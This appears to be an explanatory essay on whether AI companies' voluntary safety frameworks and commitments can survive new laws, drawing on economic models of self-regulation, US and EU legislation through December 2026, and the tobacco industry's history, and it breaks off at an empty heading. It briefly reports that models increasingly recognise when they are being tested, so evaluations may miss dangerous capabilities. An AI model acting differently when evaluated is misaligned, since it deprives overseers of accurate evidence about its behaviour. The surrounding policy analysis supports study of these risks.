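# Can Industry-Led AI Safety Survive Once Regulation Arrives?

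## What is industry-led AI safety, and what law already applies?

Industry-led AI safety is the work that AI developers do, under rules they write for themselves, to prevent their models from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping their operators' control. The developers are a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX), that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023 these companies have largely decided for themselves how to test such models and what result would be bad enough to hold one back. Governments have now begun to make law on the same subject.

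Self-governance, or self-regulation, means that companies, alone or together, write and apply rules for their own conduct that no law requires. For example, a supermarket may choose to take milk off the shelf two days before the date on the carton, and it can legally drop that rule at any time. External regulation means binding rules that a government makes and that people outside the company enforce. For example, a council sets a speed limit, and the police can fine drivers who break it, even those who think it is too low.

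Much ordinary regulation mixes the two. Many countries require food manufacturers to write and follow their own plans for preventing contamination, and inspectors check the factories against those plans. This is called management-based regulation, because the law requires companies to have a plan but does not dictate its contents. Another mix is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which takes complaints about stockbrokers in the United States and is supervised by a government agency.

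### What the companies do

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks follow "if-then" logic. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company adds safeguards or delays the release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. That count covers documents rather than conduct, but the report also notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that kind of help to novices. The report also describes how models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which means the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

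Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. They have usually done so at a government's invitation, as at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares nine sets of frontier AI rules. The Seoul text is among the lightest of the nine. CSIS attributes this to probable negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit, and interprets it as a wish for flexibility more than a wish to do little, though the text alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

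Developers also let outsiders test their models. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to give a testing centre in the US Commerce Department access to models before release. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is supposed to be independent, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). So outside testers are not always free of political pressure, and companies can decline voluntary testing.

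The companies' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. According to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023), the announcement came a week after President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of frontier AI safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum is funded by member fees and says it does not lobby.

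To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Members have also agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models (such as a trick that gets past a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and newly found capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates this agreement to March 2025. The sharing is voluntary and limited to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

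None of this gives the Forum power over its members. Its published tasks do not include inspecting a company, fining it or stopping a release. Representatives of the member companies make up its board, so those companies would control any such power meant to restrain them.

The AI industry's voluntary commitments may be weak, but much of AI governance has depended on them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six ways of governing AI, from American rules on medical devices to the EU's AI Act. He classes the laboratories' voluntary commitments as self-governance and judges them the weakest institutional design of the six, but includes them as the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. Rost notes that the ratings are his own judgement, and his description of voluntary commitments as the operative mechanism becomes less accurate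 as new laws come into force.

### From July 2023 to December 2026

CSIS recounts most of the legal steps up to June 2026. Press reports and official announcements carry the story on from there.

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- July 2023: Four of the seven found the Frontier Model Forum.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety, with a computing-power threshold for frontier models that state legislators later borrow.
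- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a strict frontier AI bill that much of the industry had opposed.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same state senator.
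- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- December 2025: President Trump orders the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand, and the White House begins to consider government review of such models before release.
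- June 2026: Trump settles for a voluntary scheme, under which companies may give the government early access to their models.
- June 2026: The federal government uses export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
- July 2026: The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a plan for AI regulation, and Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that they agree on independent testing but not on Washington's role.
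- September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), though the three plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits, which he calls "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report.
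- 15 November 2026: California's attorney general sues OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, as announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces the accord's first deadlines, among them the hiring of an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
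- December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signers of ten British-drafted principles for responsible development, reports LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The law in force

As of early December 2026, California and the European Union have binding rules for frontier models in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Developers can already register, and the state's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's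 *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were before Congress on 4 December.

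The Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national law with federal preemption, meaning it would override state laws. The three December bills would instead leave stronger state laws in place. Much also depends on how officials apply existing laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well outside the state.

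### Three meanings of "survive"

Whether self-governance can survive regulation depends on what would count as surviving.

Survival might mean that self-governance remains a substitute for law, where the government makes no rules on a subject and leaves it to the companies. The September 2026 accord is an arrangement of this sort, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the United States as sticking to a self-regulatory framework. Survival in this sense ends once a binding rule covers the subject in a given place. In California, a binding rule began to cover large developers' publication of safety frameworks in January 2026.

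Self-governance might also survive by becoming law. Legislators take a practice that companies already follow and make it compulsory, so the practice continues but companies can no longer drop it. There are signs of this in the American states, where CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The signers of the White House accord also allowed for this, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. But a resemblance between company rules and law does not prove that legislators copied the companies. CSIS describes the two as evolving together, with many of the same firms, academics and campaign groups working on the company frameworks, the state bills and the European code at the same time.

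Finally, self-governance might survive as practice that goes beyond what the law requires. SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. A company in California therefore governs itself when it pays for a thorough outside test, as does a company that warns competitors about a newly found flaw through the Frontier Model Forum. No statute forbids this work, and it lasts as long as companies have a reason to do more than the minimum.

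Whether industry-led AI safety survives regulation can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose Congress required outside testing of frontier models next year, using methods the laboratories had developed. Self-governance would no longer be a substitute for law on outside testing, but it would have succeeded as material for law. It would still be unclear whether the companies would keep testing for anything the statute left out.

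Some critics argue that a company destroys the case for trusting it when it asks the public to trust its own safety rules while lobbying to stop binding ones. They think the voluntary rules serve mainly to prevent legislation, and that legislators should not accept them as a substitute.

Others argue that company rules and public rules can support each other, because developers are closest to where the risks begin and their efforts can "inform or reinforce public policy" (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*). On this view, a company can oppose a particular bill and still do safety work that the public can use and lawmakers can later use too.

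## Why do companies regulate themselves, and which reasons outlast a new law?

Companies regulate themselves for both commercial and political reasons. The commercial reasons are that customers may pay more for a product they trust and good engineers may prefer a careful employer. A company acts for a political reason when it expects a law and hopes that some restraint now will spare it a costlier rule later. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, divide the economic research on self-regulation in the same way. The distinction helps predict how a new law will affect self-regulation, because customers and engineers can still favor careful companies after the law takes effect, but companies can no longer hope to prevent it.

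In practice, one safety programme can serve both purposes. Fleckinger and Glachant separate them by counting only measures that go beyond the profitable ones. A factory that saves money by mending a leaking solvent tank would have mended it anyway, so only clean-up that loses money needs a political explanation.

### Heading off a law

Forestalling means regulating oneself to make a law less likely or weaker. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares this to business competition. An established company can sometimes keep a newcomer out of its market, for example by building so much capacity that the newcomer could not make a profit. The paper treats citizens as newcomers to politics. Citizens who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and campaign, and they will do so only if they expect the law's benefits to outweigh the time and money this takes.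 A company can therefore keep them from campaigning by giving them part of what they want.

Suppose a clean-air law would be worth 50 to the residents of a town, and winning it would cost them 30, so they campaign for it. But if the local factory first cuts its smoke by half, the law would bring them only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. The factory avoids the full clean-up. The residents are also slightly better off, because they get cleaner air worth 25 without campaigning, while a successful campaign would have left them with 20.

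Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to regulate themselves, using data on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat, and found that companies cut their releases as membership rose. But a place with many conservationists also has many customers and neighbours who dislike pollution, so some of the effect may be commercial.

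Once legislators pass a law, companies can no longer forestall regulation of whatever it covers by regulating themselves, but they may still try to forestall the next law. California's SB 53, for example, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but a developer may still hope that good conduct will dissuade Congress from requiring outside testing.

### Safety work or lobbying: an example with numbers

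A company that wants to avoid a law can lobby against it as well as regulate itself, and the two methods compete for the same money. In an invented example, a law would cost a company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 60. A safety programme costs 20 and lobbying costs 10. Either one alone would cut the chance of the law passing to 20%, and both together would cut it to 5%.

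| What the company does | Spending | Chance of the law | Total expected cost | Total if the public discounts lobbying | Total if the law is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Safety programme only | 20 | 20% | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Lobbying only | 10 | 20% | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| Both | 30 | 5% | 35 | 50 | 130 |

At first the company does best to lobby and skip the programme, for a total cost of 30. The programme would be worthwhile on its own, since it lowers the total cost from 60 to 40. But lobbying reduces the chance of the law by the same amount for half the money. Once the company is lobbying, adding the programme reduces that chance by only another 15 percentage points, which is worth 15 to the company but costs 20.

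If the public and its representatives discount what lobbyists tell them, lobbying alone cuts the chance of the law only to 50%. The company then spends 10 on lobbying to save 10, and lobbying adds nothing to what the programme achieves. The programme alone is now the cheapest choice, at 40, so a purely selfish company will do safety work.

If the law is certain, neither method can prevent it, so the company does best by doing only what the law requires. It will keep the programme only if doing so saves it more than 20 elsewhere, for instance through fewer lawsuits or cheaper compliance.

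### Bargaining under threat

A company can also negotiate a voluntary agreement, in which it settles on a standard with a regulator and the regulator refrains from seeking a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled such agreements for polluters in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They found that a single company and its regulator can always reach a deal that benefits both. How much pollution the deal removes depends on the regulatory threat, meaning how likely the company thinks a law is if it refuses.

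Fleckinger and Glachant, who build on this work, write the company's condition for accepting a deal as an inequality:

C(deal) ≤ p × C(law) + (1 − p) × C(now)

Here C is the cost of a given amount of clean-up, p is the chance that a law passes if the talks fail, and "now" is whatever the company already does on its own. A company that does nothing yet and would pay 100 under the law will accept a deal that costs up to 30 if p is 30%, or up to 80 if p is 80%. The regulator also gains, because a deal is certain and saves the effort of passing a law.

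Segerson and Miceli find that a strong enough threat can produce the ideal amount of clean-up, but doesn't guarantee it. A deal may also make the same clean-up cheaper by letting the company choose its own methods. If work that costs 100 under the law costs 70 under a deal, the company would agree to all of it once p, the chance that the law passes, reaches 70%.

Companies can weaken the threat of a law before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the company first cleans up a little. A law would then achieve less, so the regulator puts less effort into passing one. That makes a law less likely (p falls), and the company gets an easier deal. Society ends up worse off than if the company had waited. But early self-regulation helps society if the regulator can only legislate and cannot make deals. It makes no difference to overall welfare if the regulator can influence how strict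 a law is but not whether it passes. In American AI policy, companies similarly wrote their own rules for three years before the White House accord of September 2026, though it is hard to tell whether those rules softened the accord.

Lobbying also affects p, the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models that chance as the outcome of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. Even with this lobbying, a voluntary agreement that benefits society always emerges in the model, and it is more efficient than the law would be. But the inequality still holds, so the more the polluters' lobby reduces p, the less the company has to offer.

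The bargaining motive also disappears when the law comes first. As Fleckinger and Glachant point out, a company has no reason to make a deal with a regulator who has already legislated. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice came after the AI Act, but companies use it to comply with the Act rather than offering it in place of a law.

An American programme called 33/50 gives some idea of what companies do when there is little threat. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They received publicity and certificates, and faced no penalty if they dropped out. According to the EPA, releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

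Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, doubted that the programme had caused the fall in releases. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Only some of the plants had also made their own commitment to the EPA. After allowing for other differences, they found no link between a plant's commitment and a fall in its releases. The parent company's pledge might still have lowered releases equally at plants with and without their own commitment. Earlier work by Bi and Khanna, which included plants whose companies had never joined, did find that participation was associated with lower releases.

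The same research suggests that pressure from conservation groups does not always lead companies to volunteer. Vidovic and Khanna report that, in Bi and Khanna's data, plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, were less likely to join, perhaps because companies there fear accusations of greenwashing. Plants that inspectors had visited more often, or penalised, under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join. Strict enforcement of a binding law may therefore encourage companies to volunteer for more than it requires.

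### Do voluntary rules reduce the demand for law?

Companies can forestall regulation only if people ask for less of it once companies act. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes, in which companies limited their own environmental damage, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

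This worked even on activists and officials, who might have been harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. The effects were strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A company that wants to forestall a law therefore has reason to recruit its rivals, and one prominent holdout can spoil the strategy for the rest. As of April 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

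The experiments were about pollution, and people may react differently to AI. A safety framework that describes how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could reassure readers that the company is careful, or alert them to a danger they had not heard of. Both surveys below link a greater sense of risk with more support for regulation, so alerting readers could well increase the demand for law.

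Surveys give mixed evidence on whether trust in AI companies reduces that demand. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the companies more were less supportive of regulation in most of the statistical models, though the result depended on whether the model included perceived risk. A seven-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Its respondents also chose between packages of AI rules. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Neither survey tested whether a voluntary safety programme changes people's support for regulation, so it remains uncertain how well the findings of Malhotra and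 colleagues apply to AI.

### Shaping the law that comes

A company that doesn't expect to defeat a law may still influence what it contains. If legislators adopt a practice the company already follows, the company has little to change, while its rivals may have to start from nothing. The company can also show legislators that the practice is workable, which may help the public as well as the company.

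This motive weakens once the law is in force, because the main text is settled. It doesn't disappear, since officials still have to write guidance and legislators elsewhere may copy the law. It remains stronger under management-based regulation, because each company still writes its own plan.

A company may also benefit from a bad law. De Bettignies and Robinson describe a company that lobbies for inefficient rules and then profits from being a "good citizen" under them. The rules leave a social problem unsolved, and employees who care about it value the chance to help. The company keeps part of that value, for instance by paying them less than they would otherwise demand. The company does real good, but its lobbying helped create the need for it. De Bettignies and Robinson conclude that corporate responsibility can make society better or worse off, depending on how much it costs to influence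 the rules.

### Reputation, liability, customers and staff

Some reasons for safety work have little to do with forestalling a law, such as protecting a reputation that a company shares with its rivals. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry had to worry about the conduct of its weakest member. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a comparable AI disaster to damage every AI developer's reputation. This motive persists under a law, because people can lose faith in an entire industry even if the company at fault broke no rule.

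Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can also outlast a new law. A safety statute need not stop victims from suing, though legislators may limit lawsuits. For example, a California bill, SB 813, would give liability benefits to AI companies verified by licensed private bodies, according to Thomas. Such a law would make companies less afraid of being sued but give them a new reason to pass the checks.

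Liability may be a weak motive for companies to guard against the most serious AI risks, with or without a safety law. Thomas argues that developers will discount the cost of a catastrophe because they could never pay the full damages. In 2025 Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that many start-ups could not. The largest start-ups have grown a great deal since, but a disaster could cost far more than $20 billion.

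Insurance could reward careful companies with lower premiums. Trout finds that existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, although insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Almost all policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore save little or nothing on premiums by preventing several of the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to address. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. His employer would have an interest in that market, though he states that it did not fund the research.

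Companies also still have customers after a law passes, but those customers reward only some kinds of safety. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activism, finds that companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no regulator is active, but that their motive changes when one is. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), cites evidence that consumers care about price but not much about corporate responsibility. According to Trout, competition encourages developers to stop models from inventing facts because customers notice when it happens, but developers gain little in the market by reducing a small chance of catastrophe because customers cannot easily tell whether they have done so.

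Staff may be better placed to judge because they can see how much testing a company does. Those in California can also move to a rival easily, since the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. Trout recalls that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The episode showed how much power staff can have, and a new law does not take that power away, although in this case they used it to support Altman rather than to demand more safety.

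The last motive is conviction. Some AI leaders appear to believe that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Someone who believes this has a reason to prevent it whatever the law requires, so this motive outlasts a new law. Conviction can also lead to haste, because someone who thinks that the first company to build very powerful AI will decide humanity's future may conclude that the safest course is to build it first.

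### Free-riding and the competitive race

Even companies with good reasons to want safety may not pay for it, because they can free-ride on the trust that other companies' safety work earns. The 33/50 programme allowed this on a small scale within companies. The EPA recognised a parent company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so the other plants shared the credit. Safety research also allows free-riding. Trout notes that it often requires a large upfront investment and produces ideas that rivals can use, which discourages any one company from funding enough of it.

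Free-riding makes a voluntary agreement less likely when many companies have to join, as Segerson and Miceli found, but it doesn't make one impossible. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that would face a pollution tax if it missed a collective target. Some companies had reason to join and meet the target even though others would benefit without contributing. So a few large AI developers might accept the cost of preventing a law on behalf of the rest. But companies in this model join largely because the whole industry is threatened, and a law already in force would remove that threat.

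Competition also penalizes companies for being careful. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to spend a month on extra safety tests. The tests cost each company 5. If only one company tests, its rival releases first and takes customers worth 25 from it. Each company's tests also make an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth 10 to each company. If both test, each gains 15. If only one tests, it loses 20 and its rival gains 35. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so neither tests, although both would be better off if both did.

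A law can change this. If a company that skips the tests is sure to be fined more than 20, each company does better to test, and both end up 15 better off than without the law. A safety-minded company may therefore want a rule that binds its rivals, so that it doesn't lose customers to a company that does less.

Rost describes the same pressure on voluntary commitments, because rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models in 2026 and cited its competitors' progress. He writes that competition left Anthropic "no choice". That seems too strong, since a company can choose to accept slower growth, though that would have been expensive.

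A company that asks for regulation may also hope to burden smaller competitors. Thomas considers this a lesser worry for frontier AI, because models already cost billions of dollars to build and compliance would add little to that. The worry would be more serious if a law also covered small developers. A national law also cannot fully end a race that includes foreign developers unless it applies to the models they sell in that country.

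The level of the legal minimum also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it, with the two sharing the profits. Legal minimums slightly above what the companies would choose on their own can make both better off and the technology safer. In effect, the law lets each company commit to a level of safety it could not credibly promise alone. But a low minimum for the second company can lead the first to cut its own safety spending and leave the second to make up the difference. The final product may then be less safe than it would be without regulation.

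A weak law can also backfire by removing a company's reason to forestall a strict one. For example, a company might be spending 20 units on safety to prevent a strict law when legislators pass a weak one that requires only 5. If the weak law satisfies the people who wanted a strict one, the company no longer has a political reason to spend the other 15.

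## Does lobbying against regulation discredit self-governance?

AI developers publish safety rules and lobby on AI law at the same time. Critics who think that the lobbying discredits the rules argue roughly as follows:

1. Voluntary safety rules can stand in for a law only if there is good reason to expect companies to keep them when that becomes expensive.
2. Nobody outside the company can enforce the rules, so this expectation has to rest on something else, such as the company's sincerity or its fear of a stricter law.
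3. Lobbying against binding safety rules undermines whatever the expectation rests on.
4. Leading AI companies lobby against binding safety rules.
5. Therefore, their voluntary rules cannot stand in for a law.

The conclusion applies only to self-governance as a substitute for law. Someone who accepts it can still want legislators to copy good company rules and want companies to do more than the law requires.

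Critics who share the third premise disagree about whether lobbying undermines the companies' sincerity, the threat of regulation, the companies' claim that competition keeps them from being safer alone, or the public's trust. A company can fail on one of these and not another, for example by being sincere but still losing the public's trust.

Much of the argument about AI dates from the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage, and be able to shut them down in an emergency. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

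### Were the promises sincere?

The simplest charge against a company that fights a safety law is that it never meant its safety promises. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), who had both resigned from OpenAI, came close to saying this in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, an open letter to California's leaders. They pointed out that OpenAI had already agreed to most of SB 1047's requirements in its White House and Seoul commitments. The main difference was that the bill would make developers show that they were keeping their word. They argued that OpenAI's opposition therefore raised "questions about the strength of those commitments".

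A company that intends to keep its safety promises can still dislike a law that requires the same things. Such a law adds paperwork and legal risk, and the company can no longer change its rules when it learns something new. Someone who always pays friends back may still refuse to sign a contract with a large penalty for paying a day late.

How strongly a company's opposition to a bill suggests insincerity depends on the bill. Suppose that half of all companies are sincere, and that 40% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones would oppose a certain bill. When a company opposes it, the chance that the company is sincere falls from 50% to about 33%. If the bill just makes existing promises binding, perhaps only 10% of sincere companies would oppose it. If 80% of insincere companies still would, the chance falls to about 11%. SB 1047 was between these two cases because it repeated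 many existing promises but added penalties.

OpenAI replied that opposing one bill is not opposing all regulation. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It argued that federal agencies have the national security expertise and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The letter named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One backed the government's AI testing centre, another widened access to research resources, and the third supported AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required it to do what SB 1047 required.

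It is also easy for a company to favor a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Lawfare judged that waiting for Congress probably amounted to self-regulation. OpenAI's later conduct gives its reply more support. OpenAI (2025) told California that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with a binding law, though it said this while asking the state to avoid duplicate requirements. The reply is most convincing when a company names a binding rule it would accept and then supports it.

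It is also hard to call a company sincere or insincere when its people disagree. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including xAI's head of legal, signed a statement that supported SB 1047 and called safety testing and reasonable safeguards "feasible and appropriate". The people who write a safety framework may be sincere while their colleagues lobby against a law, so their sincerity matters less than which group prevails when the framework becomes expensive to follow.

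### Tobacco's voluntary promises

Tobacco is the strongest historical case of insincere self-governance. After research linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and set up a research committee. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* says that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices. In January 1954 the committee published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement in which the companies promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

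Ten years later, nine American manufacturers set up the Cigarette Advertising Code. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) traces the code's origins to the smoking scare of 1953. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer) reports that the code was supposed to ban advertising aimed at young people and fraudulent health claims, with an enforcement arm to screen advertisements in advance. On paper, this was stronger than the Frontier Model Forum, which has no published power to stop a release.

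*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) cites an internal 1989 planning document, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, which showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. They promoted them anyway, to keep out binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Britain's first agreement, in 1972, included "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings did not become compulsory there until 1991.

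In Lebanon, too, the companies proposed voluntary measures to forestall regulation, and said so in their own documents. *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 industry letter that proposed a voluntary marketing code as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government". A later plan recommended having a list of concessions ready in case legislation was threatened, in the hope of putting the matter "to bed".

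In the United States, the tobacco industry ran a campaign that was supposedly meant to urge parents to keep their children from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the industry introduced the campaign in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and used it to reassure politicians rather than to reach parents.

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco industry in 1999, and in 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first corrections on prime-time television to November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

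*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, noting that both funded academic research and conferences. It also mixes quotations from recent critics of AI regulation with older ones from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and invites readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but people can make the same argument honestly. Tobacco companies called for more research while hiding what they already knew, whereas someone who says that the science of AI safety is immature may be right.

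Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas Sam Altman has said that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us". An AI developer can also remove a dangerous capability and still have a product to sell, while cigarettes harm people in ordinary use.

Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict is between a company's interest in profit and the public interest, and that the product only determines how much harm results, so they would not accept that tobacco is a special case. Toner and McCauley (2024), two former members of OpenAI's board, reached a similar conclusion about AI. According to a summary of their article, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, they argue that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. If they are right, self-governance is inadequate even at a company that never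 lobbies.

### Corporate political responsibility

Research on corporate political responsibility offers a way to decide which lobbying should count against a company. *CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) defines the term as a company disclosing its political activities and advocating policies that benefit society and the environment. The paper argues that a company's lobbying can affect the environment more than its operations do, yet most ratings of corporate responsibility ignored lobbying.

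Lyon and colleagues criticize companies that take a position in public while funding lobbying against it. The heads of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement but supported a lobbying group that wanted the country to leave. Lyon and colleagues also quote a senator who accused oil companies of playing a double game through the American Petroleum Institute.

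They ask companies to disclose their political activity, to align it with their public statements, and to support laws that would let them act responsibly without losing out to competitors. They don't expect a company to support a law that would seriously damage it. An oil company would not have to support a ban on fracking, but it could reasonably support limits on greenhouse gases from fracking, which would cost it little.

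By this standard, an AI developer need not support a ban on frontier models, but one that publishes a safety framework should support a law requiring every developer to publish one. This seems fairer than treating all opposition to regulation as bad faith, because it compares a company's lobbying with its own stated policy.

Economists and political thinkers such as Milton Friedman and Robert Reich have argued that companies should stay out of politics altogether. Friedman wanted them to pursue profit within the rules of the game, and Reich thought staying out showed respect for the political process. Lyon and colleagues reply that American businesses already help write the rules, spending about $2.6 billion a year on lobbying.

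However, outsiders often cannot apply the alignment test. Lyon and colleagues note that American rules require companies to disclose how much they spent lobbying on an issue but not which policies they favoured. A study of 100 of the world's largest corporations found that nearly half disclosed nothing about their political involvement.

### Does lobbying remove the threat of a law?

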